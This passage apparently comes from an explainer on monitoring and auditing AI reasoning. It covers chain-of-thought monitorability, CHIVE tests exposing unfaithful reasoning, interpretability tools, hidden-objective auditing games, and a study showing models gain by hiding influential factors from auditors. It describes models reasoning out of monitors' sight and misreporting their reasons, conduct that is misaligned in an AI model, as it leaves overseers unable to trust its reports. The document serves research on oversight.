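A chain of thought is most informative when the model can't do the task without it, because the text must then contain at least some of the intermediate steps. Such cases are becoming less common. The UK AI Security Institute measured how hard a maths problem models could solve with no written working. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a student who is strong at competition maths about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model tested solved problems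 that would take about 6 minutes.

The institute also told models to leave certain things out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the tests used explicit instructions, they don't show how often models leave things out unprompted. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than its authors had expected.

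OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studies what makes chains of thought easier or harder to monitor. Language models first learn to predict text, and *perplexity* measures how badly they do it. The study found that models with lower perplexity can reason better without writing, as can models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make it easier for a model to control its chain of thought. Wang and colleagues call reasoning without writing and control over the chain of thought imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models improve. This is awkward for developers, because lowering perplexity is one of their main goals.

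Written reasoning is still worth reading. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors catch more misbehaviour when they can read a model's reasoning than when they can see only its actions, and that longer reasoning usually reveals more.

### A wrong range for a random number

Someone asked Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to explain an animation script. The script contained this function:

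randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. Gemma usually worked through these steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9.

Karvonen and colleagues found this mistake with CHIVE, a program that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. Most of the conversations come from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. CHIVE works in four steps:

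1. It runs the model 30 times on each prompt.
2. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising that behaviour in a single response.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, runs the model 30 more times on each version, and counts the behaviour again using the same question.
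4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

For randomNum, the agent suspected the names "max" and "min". The table shows how often Gemma gave the wrong range after various edits.

| Version of the prompt | Wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
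| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added on what each parameter really does | 73% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |

The two names together evidently suggest a range to Gemma so strongly that it disregards arithmetic it has just done correctly. Either name alone has little effect. Gemma did no better when shown only the function, so the rest of the script didn't cause the error.

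The same method can expose an incomplete chain of thought without a planted hint. Karvonen and colleagues asked a Qwen model to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the researchers moved the show to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses (13%), close to the 14% expected from picking two shows at random. Being last may count against a show, so fame could still have played some part, but fame alone can't explain why the model originally chose this show every time.

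In another conversation, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model portrayed Wilson as peace-seeking in 29 of 30 responses. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the character was peace-seeking in only 3 responses. In 27 of the 30 responses about Wilson, the model planned the geopolitics in its reasoning but didn't mention how to portray him. A reader would have found nothing false in most of those chains of thought, but also no sign that the model would make Wilson peace-seeking.

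### True and false claims

Karvonen and colleagues rely on the experiments rather than CHIVE's written explanations, many of which are probably wrong in part or miss an important cause. They turn each experiment into a claim that a specific edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate by 50 points or more, and as false if it moved the rate by 15 or less. They discard everything in between to keep out most chance results, because batches of 30 responses can easily differ by 10 points when nothing has changed.

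By these thresholds, "renaming the parameters to a and b matters" is true, because the rate fell by 83 points. "Adding a comment matters" is false, and "renaming them to upper and lower matters" is neither true nor false. The false claims are plausible, because each describes an edit that the agent chose to test.

The researchers also removed claims whose causes were vague, whose edits changed several things at once, or whose results didn't recur when another agent repeated the edit. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims. Using all 4,433 didn't change the main result below.

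### Three tools for reading internal activity

Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that turn a model's internal activity, the numbers called *activations*, into something a person can read:

- An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A user selects part of a conversation and asks, for instance, what the model is treating as the function's range.
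- A **natural-language autoencoder** writes a free-form description of the activation at a single token. The user chooses the tokens but can't ask a question.
- A **sparse autoencoder**, the tool that also appeared in the planted-rule tests, lists named features. In this test the user saw the 15 most active ones at each chosen token.

The user was again an AI agent. It read a conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It either had no tool or could call one tool up to five times. It couldn't edit the prompt or change the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The table gives the agent's AUROC for telling true claims from false ones.

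| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two of the tools made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers found no gain when they allowed more calls and more tokens per call, had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, or switched to a smaller Qwen model, with and without written reasoning.

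### Topics without causes

The tools' output usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 claims where the edit did matter, searching the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for statements of the form "X causes Y". They found one for 3 of the claims (0.6%). The figure rose to 1.2% when they included every token, in case the agent had been looking in the wrong places.

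A judge found at least one weaker clue in 47% of the true claims, but also in 30% of the false ones. Most of these clues repeated something the agent could already see in the conversation, and adding them to its predictions raised the AUROC by 0.001.

The absence of a connection also biased the agent toward predicting that an edit would do nothing. With the natural-language autoencoder, its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

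In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. An agent estimated how likely Gemma was to stop recommending it if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma was distinguishing models that can generate text from models that can't, so the agent correctly lowered its estimate from 50% to 25%.

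In the other case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool listed in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. The agent wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the autoencoder, the agent had leaned towards the right answer.

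Karvonen and colleagues consider several reasons for the failure. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case a tool would have to examine the model's weights or trace its computation. Or the information may be there, but current tools miss it. Their experiment can't show which explanation is right. It also can't show how well a perfect tool would do, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them.

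### Audits of models with a hidden trait

The same kinds of tool have done well elsewhere. In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a trait that it conceals, such as a secret objective, and see whether an auditor can discover it. Karvonen and colleagues cite three studies where such tools clearly helped: *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by Samuel Marks and colleagues, *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* (2025) by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, and *AuditBench* (2026) by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues. (Marks also worked on CHIVE.)

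The auditor in these games is looking for an active concept that the conversation doesn't explain. Suppose researchers have trained a model to keep the word "moon" secret. An auditor can start a conversation about cooking, read which concepts are active just as the reply begins, and notice "moon" because nobody had mentioned it. In the randomNum conversation, however, "max" and "min" are active because they are in the script, along with hundreds of other things. The auditor has to work out which of them affected the reply, and a list of active concepts doesn't show that.

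This probably matters more than whether somebody planted the behaviour. Zhong and colleagues planted rules in their models, but sparse autoencoders didn't help there either, and their auditors also had to pick the deciding inputs from a visible list. How researchers train a hidden trait into a model can also affect how visible it is, so a method that works in one game may not work in another.

Defenders of these tools often say they are meant to suggest hypotheses that can then be tested by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined this defence using four published cases where a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some odd behaviour. In one, a model kept stating a wrong answer even though its own reasoning had reached the right one, because it had memorised the problem with an incorrect solution. The researchers described each behaviour to two older Claude models without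 revealing the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The tool's suggestions were good, but the older models could usually produce them from a description of the behaviour. However, four cases is a small sample, and the argument doesn't apply to scanning thousands of conversations for something odd, because nobody has a behaviour to describe yet.

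Scanning is closer to what Anthropic wants from tools that read activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that its interpretability team now works partly on monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that the models don't put into words. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations. A monitor can be useful without identifying causes. If "this is a test" shows up in the activations while a model is writing an ordinary report, someone can look into it, and a false alarm wastes only their time.

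But the questions people most want answered are often causal, such as whether a model behaved well because it had detected a test that its text never mentioned. There may be no clean edit that settles this, which is why people turn to activations. CHIVE's claims are easier to check, since anyone with access to the model can run the edit. Karvonen and colleagues regard failure on these easier claims as a bad sign for the harder ones. This evidence is indirect, because a tool could be poor at finding which words in a prompt matter and still be good at detecting when a model suspects a test without mentioning it.

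### Training a model to predict itself

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments to train models. They showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to answer yes or no correctly. They used about 37,000 claims for the small Qwen model and 40,000 for the large one. The large model had investigated itself, so its results can't come from copying a stronger investigator.

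Both models became much better at predicting the effects of edits in conversations they hadn't seen, including some from PETRI, an automated tool that puts models through risky scenarios. None of the training data came from PETRI. By the end, the models predicted these effects about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did when reading the same conversations. They also improved on hint tests, which the training hadn't included. Earlier training of this kind had carried over only from one type of hint to another.

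On hints, the trained model became better at ranking cases by how likely the verdict was to change if the hint was removed, but it still predicted far too few changes. When the user's opinion had changed the large model's verdict, the trained model answered "yes, removing it would change my answer" only 11% of the time, up from zero.

To test whether a trained model draws on inside knowledge of its own workings, the researchers trained Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion parameters, on claims about themselves and about each other. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. The models seem to learn how a particular model tends to behave, as an outsider could. However, an earlier study found an inside advantage for the same two models on hint tests, so the question is still open.

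Training models to explain themselves worked less well. The model had to answer "Why did you do that?" by naming causes and the edits that would demonstrate them. The table shows how often its explanations named the hint as a cause, both when the hint had changed the answer and when it hadn't. A good explainer would score high in the first column of each pair and low in the second.

| Explainer | Opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | Exam hint mattered | Exam hint didn't matter |
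|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen, trained | 84% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Large Qwen, trained | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |
| Opus 4.8, explaining the large Qwen | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

After training, the small model's explanations cited the hint whether or not it had affected the answer. Opus's explanations did the same on opinion questions. The small model's acknowledgement rate for opinions rose from 1% to 84%, but that rate alone doesn't show whether the acknowledgements were accurate. A hint test therefore also needs cases where the hint had no effect. Only the large trained model distinguished the two kinds of case on both sets of questions.

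Karvonen and colleagues measured simulatability on ordinary conversations by testing whether an explanation helped another model predict the effects of edits. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Those from the trained models helped weak models but misled strong ones, because the explanations named specific edits with great confidence and were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with a 2026 study by Harry Mayne and colleagues, in which self-explanations did help predict a model's behaviour. The models in that study classified cases from tables of facts, which contain far fewer possible causes than a long conversation.

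An explanation that names a specific edit is at least easy to check. If a chatbot attributes its mistake to the names "max" and "min", a user can rename them and ask again a few times. A full CHIVE investigation, with about a dozen edits and 30 responses to each, costs one or two dollars in fees for the investigating model.

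## Auditing a system that reports its own reasons

Even at a dollar or two per CHIVE investigation, nobody will check every explanation. Whoever gives the explanations may also gain by misreporting. A lender would rather not cite a reason that could be illegal, and a model trained on an auditor's verdicts will learn to give whatever explanations score best, so how the auditor chooses what to check can affect how honest the explanations are.

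### A score for a list of reasons

In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat an audit of a model's self-reported reasons as a game. A language model answers a question and rates from 0 to 1 how much each named factor influenced its answer. The auditor then replaces one factor at a time and reruns the model. A factor's measured effect is the share of these reruns in which the answer changes.

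In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts which of two candidates is more likely to be hired. Candidate A, a white man of 28, is punctual and has three years' experience in the field. Candidate B, a Black woman of 35, has five years' experience but arrives five minutes late. The job requires punctuality and strong qualifications, and the model picks A. It still picks A if "White man" is changed to "Asian woman", but picks B if the job no longer requires punctuality.

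| Factor | Model's rating | Measured effect | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Lateness | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Job requirements | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Wording of the question | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |

The errors add up to 1.00. The model's score is the negative of that sum, −1.00, so a perfect report would score 0. The paper also reports 1 minus the average error, which is easier to read and is 0.80 here.

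### Why silence pays

Suppose that replacing a factor changes the answer half the time, so its true effect is 0.5. The auditor tries three replacements. The measured effect can come out as 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 but never as 0.5, so even an honest rating of 0.5 loses points. The expected loss is

effect × (1 − effect) ÷ number of trials = 0.5 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.083

The model loses these points only if the auditor checks the factor. An auditor with a small budget will be tempted to focus on the factors the model rates as important. If the chance of a check is proportional to the rating, for example, a factor rated zero is never checked.

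Suppose a question has two factors, with effects of 1 and 0.5, and an auditor can check only one of them. If a model rates them accurately, the auditor checks the weaker factor a third of the time, and the expected loss is 0.083/3 = 0.028. Checking the stronger factor adds no loss, because every trial changes the answer. A model that hides the weaker factor's influence by rating the two 1 and 0 is always checked on the stronger factor, so it gets a perfect score with zero loss.

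The hiring question doesn't show this problem, although the paper uses it as an illustration. All five effects there are 0 or 1, so the system does equally well by reporting honestly or saying nothing.

Giving the model a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checks creates the opposite problem. With a bonus of 0.25, a model that rates an irrelevant factor at 0.3 loses 0.09 when the auditor checks it but gains 0.25, a net gain of 0.16.

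### A fixed chance of being checked

The incentive to hide factors disappears if the auditor chooses which factors to check at random, regardless of their ratings. An honest rating of 0.5 still loses 0.083 per check, but a rating of zero now loses 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333. The noise adds the same 0.083 whatever the model reports, so it no longer affects which report is best. Zhang and colleagues prove that no other report does as well as the honest one, as long as every factor has a fixed, nonzero chance of being checked.

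Random selection uses many of the checks on factors that don't matter. The paper therefore recommends reserving a share of the checks, such as 10%, for random selection and allocating the rest by the ratings. It proves that honesty is better for the system than complete silence once the random share is large enough, with the required share depending on the noise. In the two-factor example, the system does better by hiding the weaker factor until the random share exceeds about 18%. This threshold falls to about 6% with ten trials per check instead of three. Even then, the system gains a little by rating the factor at 0.49 instead of 0.5, because this slightly lowers the chance of a check and adds almost no error. Exactly honest ratings are the system's best strategy only when all checks are random.

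### Tests on five language models

To test the theory, the researchers collected ratings and measured effects from five Qwen and DeepSeek models on 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. They then used a program to find the report with the highest payoff for each of the 4,000 records.

| How the auditor chooses | Reported honestly | Hidden | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the ratings | 63.1% | 36.9% | 0% |
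| The same, with a bonus | 36.5% | 0.4% | 63.1% |
| At random | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The 63.1% in the first row are almost certainly the factors with no effect, since the second row shows the same share as exaggerated. If so, the program hid every factor that mattered. Some of these hidden factors may be ties, because hiding a factor with an effect of exactly 1 gains nothing. Choosing 10% of checks at random brought honest reports to about 98%, presumably because few of the measured effects were between 0 and 1.

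When the language models chose from a menu of reports with the expected reward printed beside each, they almost always chose silence under proportional checking and honesty under random checking. This shows little more than that they can find the largest number. They adapted much less when they had to work out the rewards from a description of the rule. In a longer game with a running total, the two strongest models did hide more factors under proportional checking. Training could teach a model to hide factors this way without any reasoning about the rule, but the study didn't train any models.

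With no reward at stake, the models' ratings scored an average of 0.965 on maths problems, 0.783 on reading questions, 0.709 on questions about social stereotypes and 0.458 on yes-or-no questions with a list of evidence. Each reading question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the answer. If only those two matter, a model that rates all ten at zero scores 0.80, slightly above the models' average for reading.

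### What a changed answer means

One stereotype question describes an interview in which Helen did badly on the maths questions and John did very well, then asks who is good at maths. A DeepSeek model answered "John" and rated identity at zero, but changing the identities changed the answer. An auditor who chose checks in proportion to the ratings would never have tested identity. If the auditor made one check per question and chose 10% of checks at random, the chance of testing identity would be 2%, so it would take about 50 such questions to expect one test.

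Even that test's results would need careful interpretation, because the researchers' edits swap identity details between the two people. If the swap produced a story in which Helen did well and John did badly, any careful reader would change the answer too, so the model's dependence on identity would not be a sign of prejudice. The "wording" factor has a similar problem. The edit reverses the question, for example from "more likely" to "less likely". That should change the answer, but most people wouldn't call it a reason for the answer.

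Changing one factor at a time also misses joint effects. If an applicant has late payments and a low income, and either is enough for a refusal, removing just one doesn't change the decision, so both measured effects are zero. A model that truthfully rates both factors at 1 gets the worst possible score, and random checking strengthens the incentive to deny that they mattered. Testing every combination would reveal the joint effect, but ten factors have 1,024 combinations. The scores also depend on how the auditor divides the question into factors. When Zhang and colleagues merged the five factors of the stereotype questions into two, the average score rose from 0.709 to 0.794.

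A more radical remedy is to let the model decide only from the reasons it gives. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one network picks a few named concepts from an image and a second network classifies the image from those alone. The two networks could learn a code, such as "beak" for every finch, whatever the beak looks like. To discourage this, the researchers also train an adversary that picks misleading concepts, which makes such a code risky to rely on. The theory guarantees that the chosen concepts are informative, but only under assumptions about two quantities that nobody can generally estimate from data.

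### Auditing from letters alone

All these checks require running the model on edited inputs. Refused applicants who pool their letters have only the decisions and explanations, so all they can do is look for contradictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg work out how many letters the applicants would need.

In this audit, an explanation is a simple rule together with the region where it is supposed to hold, such as "we approve everyone aged 30 to 35 who earns 40,000 to 45,000 euros". To test it, the auditor looks for other people in that region and counts how many the lender refused. An explanation is bad if its rule fails for more than a chosen share of the people in its region. The auditor wants to know how many of the lender's explanations are bad.

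The number of cases an auditor needs is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population that the smallest region covers. If every region covers at least 1% of people, 10,000 cases will put about 100 or more in each, which is plenty. If a region covers one person in a billion, the auditor will probably never see anyone else in it, and so couldn't tell if the lender had invented the explanation. The paper proves that one method succeeds with a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that with substantially fewer, every method gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations.

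Regions can easily be that small. In one example, the cases lie on three thin nested shells, and the model approves cases on the inner and outer shells and refuses those on the middle one. A linear explanation of a case on the outer shell must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or cover at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of all cases, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is about one case in 1.16 billion.

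The impossibility result concerns the worst case, in which the model and explanations are constructed to defeat the auditor. Real ones may be easier to check. The result doesn't cover SHAP, which doesn't specify a region. Anchors, a method that gives rules like the one about age and income, tries to make the regions of its rules large. The paper notes that it can be audited on tables with few columns. A rule can fit its region, and so pass the test, but still mislead.

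The auditor in this setting also receives random cases and can't choose them. An auditor who could submit invented applicants inside a region would need far fewer cases. *XAudit* uses a standard bound which shows that about 740 are enough to estimate how often an Anchors rule holds, with a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, however small the region is.

### When explanations save work

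*XAudit* examines whether a model uses a particular feature, such as sex, at all. Without explanations, the auditor can submit pairs of applicants who differ only in that feature until the two applicants in a pair get different decisions. If this happens in 1% of pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one.

If a linear model gives honest counterfactual explanations, an auditor needs only one query to check whether it uses sex. The smallest change that reverses a decision runs in the direction of the weights, as it did for Ana, so it includes a change of sex only if sex has a nonzero weight.

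Other explanations help less reliably. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns over 30,000 euros. It can truthfully tell someone who earns 50,000 that "everyone from 50,000 upwards is approved", which adds no information about the threshold. So in the worst case, Anchors explanations are no better than the decisions alone, although typical ones more than halved the number of queries on one census dataset. With decision trees, the explanation is the path the case took, and the auditor changes a value on that path to explore another branch. Across three datasets, this took between 2 and 54 queries on average, compared with 9 to 905 for random pairs.

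These savings depend on the auditor knowing the type of model, choosing the queries and getting honest answers. *XAudit* uses explanations to learn about the model, whereas Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use decisions to test the explanations, so the two results don't conflict. If the provider may be lying, the auditor has to verify each explanation first, which can take more queries than ignoring the explanations and testing random pairs. And if the provider answers every query from a different model, the auditor can't detect it with any number of queries.

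### With the whole model on the table

An auditor who receives a complete named-axis model, including everything on the Vienna expert's list, can redo the sum for any applicant. Such disclosure may become more common in Germany. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges ruled that the credit agency must explain how it weighs each type of data.

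The auditor still has to check that the organisation uses this model, for example by recomputing a random sample of real decisions. If 1% of decisions came from another formula and had different scores, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one mismatch. The auditor must choose the sample, because a lender could hand over only decisions that match. Recomputing also doesn't test whether the axes are named accurately, which requires the kinds of test described for bird concepts.

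Amsterdam gave outsiders unusually good access to a readable model. The city built an explainable boosting machine, called Smart Check, that used 15 facts about each welfare applicant to decide which applications to investigate. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city stated in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* recounts that the city promptly gave the journalists its code and documentation when they asked.

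That wasn't enough to check the claim. The 15 facts didn't include nationality or sex, so checking whether the model treated groups differently required the applicants' data, which privacy law kept the city from sharing. The journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals. The first version had wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. The city reweighted the training data, which removed most of that gap. But when the city tried the new version on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones and women 22% more often than men, and the city shelved the project.

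The journalists had to trust the city's totals. They saw no sign of tampering, but the city couldn't reproduce its own split between training and test data, and some figures differed from its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. The score's name was also doubtful, because "investigation-worthy" meant that past investigators had thought an investigation was worthwhile, and the city admitted that those judgements were partly subjective.

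### Proving which model gave the explanation

Cryptography can stop a provider from swapping models while still letting it keep the model secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a bank first publishes a *commitment*, a string computed from the model's weights. The string reveals nothing about the weights, but the bank can't later find other weights that fit it. With each decision, the bank sends a LIME explanation and a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the customer check that the bank computed the explanation correctly from the committed weights without seeing those weights.

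LIME draws random variants of the applicant's data, so a bank could rerun it until LIME produced an explanation that made the bank look good. To prevent this, the bank commits to a secret random number in advance and the customer supplies another, and the sum of the two determines the variants. The bank must also fix LIME's settings beforehand or make them public.

For small neural networks, producing a proof took up to about a minute and a half on a 64-processor server. Checking one took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was about 13 kilobytes. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, so these figures are little guide to the time or proof size for a large model.

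The proof guarantees that the bank followed the procedure, but not that the procedure gives a faithful explanation. LIME counted Dan's age against him with a width of 3 years and in his favour with a width of 5, and a proof would certify either result. Yadav and colleagues also point out that a bank could train a biased model to produce innocent-looking explanations and then commit to that model. Ruling this out requires a proof about the training. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost models, showing that the bank obtained the committed model by running the stated training procedure on a committed dataset. The proof would still be valid if that dataset were full of errors.
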